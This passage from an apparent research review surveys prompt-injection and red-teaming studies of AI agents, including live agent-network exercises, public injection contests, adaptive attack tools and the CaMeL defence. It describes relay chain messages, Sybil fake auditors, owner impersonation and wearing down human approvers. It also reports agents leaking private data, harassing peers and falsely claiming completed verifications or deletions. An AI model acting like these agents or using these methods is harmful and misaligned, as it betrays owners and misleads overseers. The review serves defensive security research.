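The clearest loss of protection occurs in an experimental setup where one model passes another its KV cache, the internal record it builds while reading a text, instead of a written message. A converter translates the cache for the second model, so that model doesn't have to read the text again. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 0.4% of the injected instructions when it read the hostile text itself. When it instead received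 the cache of a smaller, undefended model that had read the text, it followed about 30% with the standard converters and 44.2% with the worst one.

Most current agents exchange written messages, so these rates don't apply to them directly. But the cause is similar to the one behind GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase, because in both cases the careful model never read the attacker's words in the form it could have recognised. If an owner replaces the agent that reads incoming documents, the earlier test results no longer cover the system, even if the orchestrator is unchanged.

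## Exercises on live networks of agents

Most laboratory tests start every run with fresh agents and a route set by the testers. Agents that have run for weeks remember old conversations, have a reputation among other agents and can contact agents the attacker doesn't know about. In early 2026, two teams attacked running networks to see what difference this makes. Microsoft researchers tested an internal platform with more than 100 agents, and a mostly academic group gave twenty testers two weeks with six agents.

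### Microsoft's platform and its guardrails

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a sandboxed platform on which every agent acts for a person, and some people have several agents. The agents run on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. A timer called a heartbeat wakes each agent every few minutes, so the agents read and reply without waiting for anyone to type. They post, comment and vote in a public forum, send each other direct messages, arrange meetings, exchange currency and trade goods. They had accumulated weeks of conversation by the time of the tests.

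The platform's guardrails are basic. Agents' votes add up to a reputation score, and agents with low scores lose access to some tools. Agents must also wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limits how often they can use their tools. These measures slow down noisy or unpopular agents, but none of them checks whether a sender is entitled to what it requests.

### A chain message

In the first attack, the attacker's only action was to send one message to one agent. The message described a relay game in which the agent was to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions.

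The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each of them disclosed private data before the limits on tool use stopped the message. After six hops it returned to the first agent and kept circulating, for more than twelve minutes in all. It used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later article by some of the same researchers, makes the result sound larger by reporting that single messages spread through more than 100 agents. The whole platform had that many agents, but the test group had six, according to the original account.

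Prompt Infection and AgentWorm had already shown self-spreading prompts in the laboratory. The relay game was simpler than AgentWorm and needed only direct messages, a directory and a tool that reads the wallet. Microsoft Research counts this among the risks that testers can't reproduce with a single agent, which is true of the loop and the bill. But each agent also gave private data to another agent that simply asked for it, and testers could have found that by sending one message to one agent.

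### A false accusation and 299 comments

The second attack was meant to ruin an agent's reputation without being traceable to the attacker. The attacker persuaded an agent in good standing to post a warning on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add invented support.

The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent's comment calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted. An agent posted the accusation, which its owner had neither written nor approved.

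The agent that posted the warning also wrote 108 of the 299 comments. The other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average, so the total somewhat exaggerates their involvement. Microsoft Research doesn't say how many of them the attacker had nudged. The 30-minute wait doesn't seem to have held the first agent back. At one comment every half hour, 108 comments would have taken more than two days, so either the limit covered only new posts or the thread ran for a long time.

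The reputation score is a guardrail that an attacker can use against other agents. If an agent loses its tools when it is downvoted, a smear campaign can disable its target and punish any agent that objects. Nobody reports that this happened here, but a red team testing a platform with such a score should check for it.

### Three auditors who vouched for one another

The third attack exploited agents that check a claim with others before acting on it. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the normal sign-up. Each contacted the victim separately about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that checked with them reached only the attacker's own agents.

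The attacker used three accounts in a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. After messages from all three accounts arrived within eight seconds, one victim agent named five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, summarised each conversation and added timestamps and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's instructions to its own system prompt, where they would remain after the conversation ended.

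*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies how one agent can sway a group under controlled conditions. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which in its usual form updates each agent's opinion *x*ᵢ, a number from 0 to 1, by

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *s*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) · Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *s*ᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, or how far it holds to its first opinion, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent *j*. The weights add up to 1. Suppose ten honest agents start at 0, each with a stubbornness of 0.5, and give equal weight to every other agent. One attacker that always says 1 pulls them to about 0.09. If the attacker registers three accounts instead, they settle at 0.20. And if the honest agents have no stubbornness at all, a single attacker eventually brings them all the way to 1.

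The researchers compared the model with the behaviour of real language-model agents and found that one very stubborn or persuasive agent can sway the whole group. Making the honest agents more stubborn protects them but makes it harder for them to agree. The paper's defence gives less weight to agents that prove unreliable, and it made such cascades much less frequent. It might help less on Microsoft's platform, because newly registered auditors have no record to judge.

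Easily created identities are also common outside exercises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who could link the more than 1.5 million agents then on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. One person may have honest reasons to run several agents.

It is still unclear how much the false consensus contributed to Microsoft's result, because the exercise included no comparison with a single fake auditor. Agents that would give their wallet data to a stranger in a relay game might have answered one auditor just as readily.

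### A go-between that rewrote the request

In the fourth attack, an agent held sensitive details about its owner: a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker, who never wrote to this agent, told a second agent that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the first agent's setup and report back.

The go-between wrote its own, friendlier message instead of forwarding these words. It introduced itself as the buddy and asked what the owner hoped to do with the agent and whether anything was causing trouble. Over five messages it obtained all four kinds of detail and passed them to the attacker. The go-between's own owner didn't know about any of this.

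In OMNI-LEAK, GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase disguised a hostile request in much the same way. On Microsoft's platform, the rewriting also removed every sign of the attacker. The victim's agent could have prevented the leak only by asking why a peer needed to know about a pharmacy, or by refusing to share such details with any peer.

Microsoft Research saw the pattern elsewhere on the platform. Agents sent summaries of other agents' private messages to the attacker, in one case within seconds. Others forwarded the attacker's fake security alerts to their owners, who had no contact with the attacker. This matters for any safeguard that depends on a person's approval, because that person may be relying on text the attacker supplied.

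### Refusals that spread

Some agents turned the fake auditors away. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach social engineering by consensus. A few agents also began warning others without being instructed to. One of them began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general line about protecting its owner's private data.

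After the attacks set off a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign that a network can become more resistant. The repeated language is decent evidence that the manifesto influenced how agents worded their refusals. It is harder to say whether the manifesto caused the refusals, because the agents had also seen the earlier attacks and the discussion about them. There is no count of attacks before and after the manifesto, and no similar group of agents that never saw it. The manifesto also spread the same way as the false accusation. An agent posts something, others vote it up, and it enters the context of everyone who reads the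 forum, so an attacker could spread a manifesto this way too.

The researchers recommend limits on how many hops a message can travel, quarantine for suspected chain messages, checks that apparently separate agents are independent, and records of who told what to whom. They also want models trained to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. They tested none of these measures. Their advice that agents should require a stated reason before they act looks weak against their own attacks, because the auditors and the onboarding buddy both had a reason.

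### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a smaller network and gave its agents more power. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source program that AgentWorm attacked. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. The agents also had email accounts and could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any of their own files, including their memory and standing instructions.

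Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents, writing to them on Discord or by email, mostly as non-owners. OpenClaw also has heartbeats, but people started most of the agents' actions, and before a software update partway through, scheduled tasks often failed to run. The network was therefore much less autonomous than Microsoft's.

Several of the eleven main cases involve leaks. In one, a tester who wasn't Ash's owner asked it for help with lost emails, rejected its suggestions, accused it of breaching privacy and then said that time was running out. Ash listed the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the tester. When he asked for the contents, Ash returned the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

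In another case, the researchers planted an invented owner's social security number, bank details and medical information in Jarvis's mailbox. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when a tester asked for the emails instead, it returned them unredacted. Ash promised to reply to someone only by email, then posted the reply on a public Discord channel, which revealed that the person had told it a secret.

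Other cases show agents influencing one another:

- A tester told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with a thought and a question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small amount, under 7,000 a day, but nothing in the arrangement would have ended it.
- In an earlier attempt at such a loop, Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed twin, and stopped after about six minutes.
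- A tester persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document sat on a public site where the tester could still edit it. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash sent Flux a manipulative email intended to make it shut down. After he added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server, including one of the researchers. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without anyone asking it to.
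- A tester posing as Ash's owner reported an emergency involving a dangerous (and invented) man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, where its account happened to be suspended. The researchers ran this one after the two weeks had ended.

The constitution resembles the memory poisoning that AgentPoison and MemoryDojo tested, but the attacker could change the planted text at any time without contacting the agent again. Shapira and colleagues argue that Ash extended the attacker's control to a second agent, Jarvis, by sharing the link. However, they show only that Jarvis received the link and don't report that it followed any of the rules.

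### Refused in one form, accepted in another

*Agents of Chaos* also describes five attempts that failed. One tester asked an agent to post a fake system update containing an encoded instruction for other agents. The agent decoded it, recognised an attempt to collect data and refused. The tester then put the instructions in an image, typed fake configuration commands and wrapped requests in tags that claimed administrator rights. None of these methods worked, although the tester tried more than 14 variations of the last one. In other attempts, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails even though it had access to the files.

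Several of these failures have a successful counterpart, with a similar aim and a different approach:

| Aim | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a social security number out of a mailbox | A request for the number | A request for the emails that contained it |
| Pass as the owner | The owner's display name, used in a channel where the agent knew the tester | The same display name in a new private channel |
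| Make an agent pass on hostile instructions | An encoded instruction in a fake system update | A link to a shared rulebook that the attacker could edit |

The attack in the middle row had the worst consequences. Discord gives every account a fixed ID, and in the shared channel Ash detected that the impersonator's ID didn't match its owner's. In the new channel, Ash had no record of its earlier refusals and relied on the name alone. The impersonator got it to delete its memory and instruction files, change its own name and give him administrator access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded by using a new channel. If the exercise had ended a little earlier, impersonation would have been listed among the attacks that Ash resisted.

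An agent can also be right to refuse but have a poor reason for it. One tester emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly disbelieved the email, but they checked the claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and then each treated the other's agreement as further support. The check would have had the same result if an impostor had controlled the account. Two agents that rely on the same source give little more assurance than one, as Microsoft's fake auditors also showed.

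The agents Doug and Mira also provide a small parallel to the manifesto. The same tester asked each to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the tester was following a pattern, and Mira said it would stop accepting such requests.

The fake tags and encoded payloads failed, while urgency, blame and impersonation often worked. Based on this and their other cases, Shapira and colleagues suggest that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat to deployed agents than technical jailbreaks. That seems plausible for these two models. But the testers used only crude versions of the technical attacks, not the kind of optimised text that Chang and colleagues or Jia and colleagues produced, so the exercise is a weak comparison of the two kinds of attack.

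### What a running network adds

Some of these results depend on agents running over time. Ash accepted a false owner in a new channel because its memory of the first attempt didn't carry over, and it obeyed the constitution because the link stayed in its memory. A test that resets the agent after every attempt would miss both failures. The smear campaign also needed an agent that others already took seriously, and the agents on Microsoft's platform had built up that reputation themselves over several weeks.

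The paths were also partly unplanned, since nobody told the go-between to write a questionnaire or the forum agents to invent evidence. A laboratory test scores the outcomes its designers thought of, such as whether the right numbers reached the right address. A tester who follows a live network can find unanticipated harms, such as an agent publishing its own source code because it had mistaken itself for someone else.

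The setting of a live exercise can be unusual, though. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in the web version of their paper that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations against sharing an agent among several users and giving strangers direct access to its chat channels. They also removed default restrictions on commands and tools. Their results therefore apply best to owners who ignore the same advice. The AgentWorm researchers found such owners when they looked at public configurations, but the results apply less well to a company with a locked-down internal assistant.

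Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) suggests that the main findings aren't limited to these two networks. It summarises twelve months of exercises by the company's AI Red Team against deployed agent systems. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, which needs to succeed only once. They often learned an agent's tools and internal design just by asking, as Liang and colleagues did. They bypassed human approval most consistently, for instance by wearing the approver down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. In several exercises, the attack led to data theft or access to further systems without anyone having to do anything after the agent had started.

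The team also added "inter-agent trust escalation" to its list of failures, in which an orchestrator accepts a compromised agent's false claim about its identity or permissions. Microsoft recommends verifying identity cryptographically and never relying on an agent's own claims about its role. This would have exposed the false owner on Discord, but it would not have stopped the go-between, which was who it claimed to be. It would have stopped the auditors only if somebody had checked that they were auditors as well as verifying their accounts.

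### Missing denominators and controls

None of these sources gives a success rate. Microsoft Research reports that "many agents complied" with the fake auditors, but not how many agents were contacted. The AI Red Team describes frequencies as "high" or "very high". Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, for which one example is enough, not to estimate how often agents fail.

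The relay game comes closest to providing a disclosure rate, with six disclosures from six agents. If the six were independent, a true rate of about 60% would produce this result one time in twenty. They weren't independent, because each agent received its message from the one before. Selection is also a problem, because a chain that stopped at the second agent would have made a poor case study, and readers can't tell how many chains the researchers started. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they made many attempts and didn't record every failure.

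Without controls, it is hard to tell which part of an attack made it succeed. Comparing one auditor with three would have isolated the effect of false consensus, and posting the accusation from a newly registered account would have shown how much the first agent's reputation mattered. Huang and colleagues included a control when they tested haggling agents against absurd arguments generated from Wikipedia articles. In 1,000 rounds between two copies of GPT-5 with no special tactics, every deal left both sides better off. When the buyers used the generated arguments, some sellers accepted a loss. That difference can be attributed to the arguments, but the market had only one buyer and one seller, so it lacked the history and reputation that made the live exercise worth running.

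The mixture of models causes a similar problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, more than a year before the GPT-5 variants on the same platform, and Microsoft Research doesn't break the results down by model. Huang and colleagues observe that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection in an earlier simulated market, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. This comparison can't show that networks make good models more vulnerable, since the model and the attacks changed along with the setting. In *Agents of Chaos*, the incidents with the list of 124 emails, the social security number, the false owner and the constitution all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. They don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is more resistant, because the testers didn't try the same attacks on both models, and the Opus agents Doug and Mira also ran commands for strangers. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

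Outsiders can check one of the exercises in some detail. Shapira and colleagues published their chat and session logs, and the separate *Suggestions* page for Agents of Chaos collects corrections proposed by people who compared the paper with those logs. Such checks matter more than usual here because agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. One of Microsoft's agents told the fake auditors that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs didn't support this. Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox.

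A live network also can't be tested twice in the same state. After the manifesto, Microsoft's testers were attacking agents that had read about the previous attacks, so a falling success rate could be due to the manifesto, the agents' memories or a worse attack. An owner could avoid this problem by copying the whole network, including every agent's memory and reputation score, and restoring the copy before each attempt. The owner could then do fifty runs from the same saved state, half of them with a single change, such as one auditor instead of three. This would preserve the history that laboratory tests lack and still produce a success rate.

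## Competitions and attackers that adapt

Many laboratory tests use a list of attacks that the testers wrote in advance. OMNI-LEAK's list had ten. *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment, has 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, and 629 security test cases. A fixed list is cheap to run and lets testers compare two systems on the same attacks. But it understates risk, because developers can tune a defence to a known list, and a real attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. AgentDojo is designed to let others add adaptive attacks, but testers who run only the supplied attacks are still using a fixed list.

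### Letting the attacker learn

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two programs that adapt an injected text to the agent's behaviour. (Lipeng He is not one of the researchers named He who worked on SECRET and Agent-in-the-Middle.) One language model writes the injected text, and the agent runs with that text in its data. A second model reads the record of the run and scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The first model uses the score to write the next version, so even a failed attempt gives the attacker information. One program, TAP, follows several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. The other, a genetic search, keeps a varied collection of texts and mutates them. Each program gets about 250 attempts per task.

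He, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B with a defence called SecOPD against fixed attacks and an adaptive attack that used genetic search. Five fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 0.5% of cases, while the genetic search succeeded on 30% of tasks. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, because the search ran on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model, and the fixed attacks ran on a broader set of 420.

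Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. TAP succeeded on only 7.5% of the 40 hard tasks against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, while one fixed attack succeeded on 30% of the broader set. TAP's attacking model had just 4 billion parameters. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher rate.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the best-known case against testing with fixed lists of attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using gradient methods (which use the model's internal values to adjust the text), reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teamers. They broke all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although in the original evaluations, rates were near zero for most. The human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario, even though the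 fixed attack used for comparison failed in all of them.

Most criminals may lack the means to attack this way. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gradient methods need access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products. This limit matters less for the human results, since people typing attacks don't need the weights. The study shows that determined experts can beat these defences, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will try.

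### An email assistant with 839 attackers

Public competitions supply many human attackers at once. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants tried to take over a simulated email assistant by sending it one email. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past the defences, and the model sent a message with the right content to the right address. Participants couldn't see the model's answer, but they learned which of these steps had succeeded. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

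The competition had four levels. In Levels 1 and 2, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, which always included the attacker's email. In Levels 3 and 4, the user asked about a topic, and a retriever fetched the ten most relevant emails. Level 4 also required the attacker to steal a profit forecast from another email. The models were Phi-3 medium and GPT-4o mini, both now old.

In the first phase, the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions. This is what happened next, in rounded numbers:

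| Stage | Not flagged by a detector | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded from end to end. Retrieval was the smallest obstacle, partly because half the levels guaranteed it and partly because participants knew how the search worked. The detectors were a much bigger obstacle, flagging about 88% of the submissions that produced exactly the right message. Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time and unflagged ones 4%, so wording that escapes a detector also seems less effective against the model.

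The success rate per submission depends on both how hard an attack is and how long people spent on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams attempting each challenge that eventually solved it. On Level 4 with GPT-4o mini, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. An owner who saw only the per-submission rate of under 1% would probably not expect so many teams to succeed.

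Successful teams failed an average of 89 times against the classifier and 506 times against the judge before succeeding. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort required. The number of failed attempts also varied widely between teams, with standard deviations of 426 for the classifier and 948 for the judge.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No submission then beat GPT-4o mini with all defences on, but the organisers had changed so much at once that nobody can say which change was responsible. This phase also used only Levels 1 and 2, without a topic search. The attackers had adapted too. Of the attacks that triggered the email tool, the original text classifier caught 60% in the first phase but only 42% in the second.

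Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Against Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 32%, compared with under 5% on AgentDojo. Most of the replayed attacks must have worked before, since only about 11% of first-phase submissions triggered the tool. The comparison with AgentDojo therefore overstates how much more effective attacks are just because people wrote them.

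In a more recent test, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, with no chance to learn from failures. Ninety (18%) worked against GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2. An adaptive attacker would probably achieve much higher rates.

### Gray Swan's competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs contests with more models and more varied tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of them made the agent break a policy. Every model failed in every scenario at least once. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 4.2% and 36.8%.

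*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which dealt only with indirect injection. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer. Most tests don't require this concealment. The contest had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios covering tools, programming and use of a computer screen. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

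Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%. Scores on a difficult science test predicted little about vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The 2025 contest also showed only a weak link between capability and resistance, so buying a more capable model is not a reliable defence.

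The 27.1% success rate from 2025 isn't directly comparable with the 2026 rates, because it was calculated per user session and they were calculated per attempt. Dividing by attempts gives 3.4% for 2025 and 3.2% for 2026. Participants in 2026 could also try an attack before formally submitting it, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The tasks and models also differed between the two contests, so these figures don't show whether models have become safer.

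Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers also switched off external filters where they could and disabled extended reasoning on most models. All this favours the attacker, but the rates are averages over 464 people of very different skill, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. An expert with the same information could do better.

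Attacks transferred between models, mostly in one direction. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A company that uses one model to check another's work may therefore gain little if both come from the same developer, though neither contest tested this.

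A red team can use this finding by collecting attacks on the most resistant model it can get and trying them on its own system. It should run each attack several times, because many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them, even on the model each had originally beaten.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, reports that Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection contest several times in 2026. It also announces a three-week bug bounty against production agents, including the software around the model. Reflection, which is co-sponsoring the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. If the products' usual filters stay on, the bounty will fill a gap left by the earlier contest.

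### Success within *k* attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. An attacker who can send a hundred emails would therefore probably succeed at least once.

The formula assumes that every target is equally easy. Suppose instead that nine out of ten tasks are immune and attempts on the tenth succeed 10% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has beaten only about 10% of the tasks. Dziemian and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 look more like this case. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts successes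 in about 80% of scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13 of the 37, or 35%. They may have spread their attempts unevenly, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

The 2025 contest's organisers directly measured success within *k* attempts, using a selection of 4,700 strong attacks on 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them with ten. These figures are more useful than an average because they show how quickly defences fail under repeated attempts. But the attacks were already known to work, so an attacker starting from scratch would need more attempts.

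Developers now include similar tests in their own reports. Reflection's report on Beam describes testing with Gray Swan's contest scenarios and Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Dziemian and colleagues note that Anthropic used Shade for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside the models defending against it, and used it in training GPT-5.6. According to *PISmith* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection.

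These claims can't be ranked. A result on direct injection is weak evidence of how a model handles a poisoned email, and a relative improvement doesn't give the probability that an attacker succeeds within *k* attempts. If a new model cut the success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would fall only from 99.4% to 63%. A reader could compare two system cards only if both used the same attacks, *k* and filters, and stated whether the attacker could adapt.

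### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If persistent attackers will eventually fool the model, designers can try to limit the harm a fooled model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* takes this approach with a system called CaMeL. Five of the paper's ten authors also worked on Nasr and colleagues' study, so some critics of existing defences have also proposed an alternative.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a Python-like language. A quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and other untrusted data but can't call tools. Unlike OMNI-LEAK's orchestrator, CaMeL follows a fixed plan, so an instruction in an email can mislead the quarantined model but can't add a step to the plan.

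He, Wang and colleagues measured CaMeL's cost on AgentDojo with two small models. The attack columns are averages over five fixed attacks:

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, undefended | 61.9% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with CaMeL | 57.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 40.2% | 33.1% | 13.5% |
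| Llama 3.1 8B with CaMeL | 41.2% | 28.0% | 1.3% |

Without an attack, Qwen completed four fewer of the 97 tasks with CaMeL than without it, and Llama completed one more. The losses were larger under attack, when each model completed five to seven percentage points fewer tasks than it did undefended. He, Wang and colleagues explain that the isolation can block legitimate actions that depend on what the agent reads. "Pay the bill in this email" is an example, because the amount and the recipient aren't in the user's request.

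Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. A bank would probably accept a few more unfinished tasks to get 1.7% instead of 33.3%, while someone sorting newsletters might not. Researchers promoting a rival defence produced the table using small models, which may write poor plans. The table includes no adaptive attacks on CaMeL, so it can't show whether the design resists them where the twelve defences failed.

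A fixed plan also does not stop a planted document from supplying a false answer, because the agent can repeat the falsehood without departing from the plan.

### Thousands of attacks, a few techniques

Developers also use automated attackers to collect attacks that work, then retrain the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues tested whether the tool that finds more attacks also leads to a safer model. They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

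They then retrained models on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without following the injection, and supervised training teaches it to copy its own actions from a run without an attack. They tested the retrained models on the 40 hard AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that the models hadn't seen in training. The table shows on how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model. The last column is for the attack tool in PIPETTE, the system built by He, Wang and colleagues.

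| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The others amount to one or two tasks. The training method made a bigger difference than the choice between these two tools. PISmith's attacks hijacked Qwen on 19 tasks after reinforcement learning and on 5 after supervised training. But supervised training also made the models less useful. Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16%.

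He, Wang and colleagues suggest that both tools find a technique that works and keep rewording it, for example by telling the agent in many different ways that its original task is finished. The tools do reward variety, but they measure it in the wording. PIPETTE tries to measure it in the technique. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another model then scores how well the known techniques explain a new attack, from 0 to 1. The attack tool earns an extra reward of

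*r* = *s* · (1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* is that score. A familiar trick in new words has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing extra.

On this measure, coverage stopped growing early for RL-Hammer and PISmith but kept growing for PIPETTE. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and He, Wang and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks on both models, including 8,299 on Qwen, so we can't tell whether its success came from the variety of its attacks or the number of them.

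Independent experiments make the explanation more plausible. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker rewarded only for success produced less varied attacks as its success rate rose. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), traces the narrowing to that reward. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled failures, so training kept reinforcing attacks similar to those that had already worked. The first experiment used harmful requests typed to a model, not injections in an agent's data, but the reward problem is the same.

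The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a team has searched. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. The same caution applies to human contests. Among the 8,648 successful attacks in the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found one template, submitted only by a single participant, that worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

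The two adaptive programs succeeded on only 0% to 10% of the hard tasks against PIPETTE's full training method, across three models. PIPETTE's designers ran this test themselves, with the same small attacking model as before. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good in their own designers' tests.

### One agent at a time

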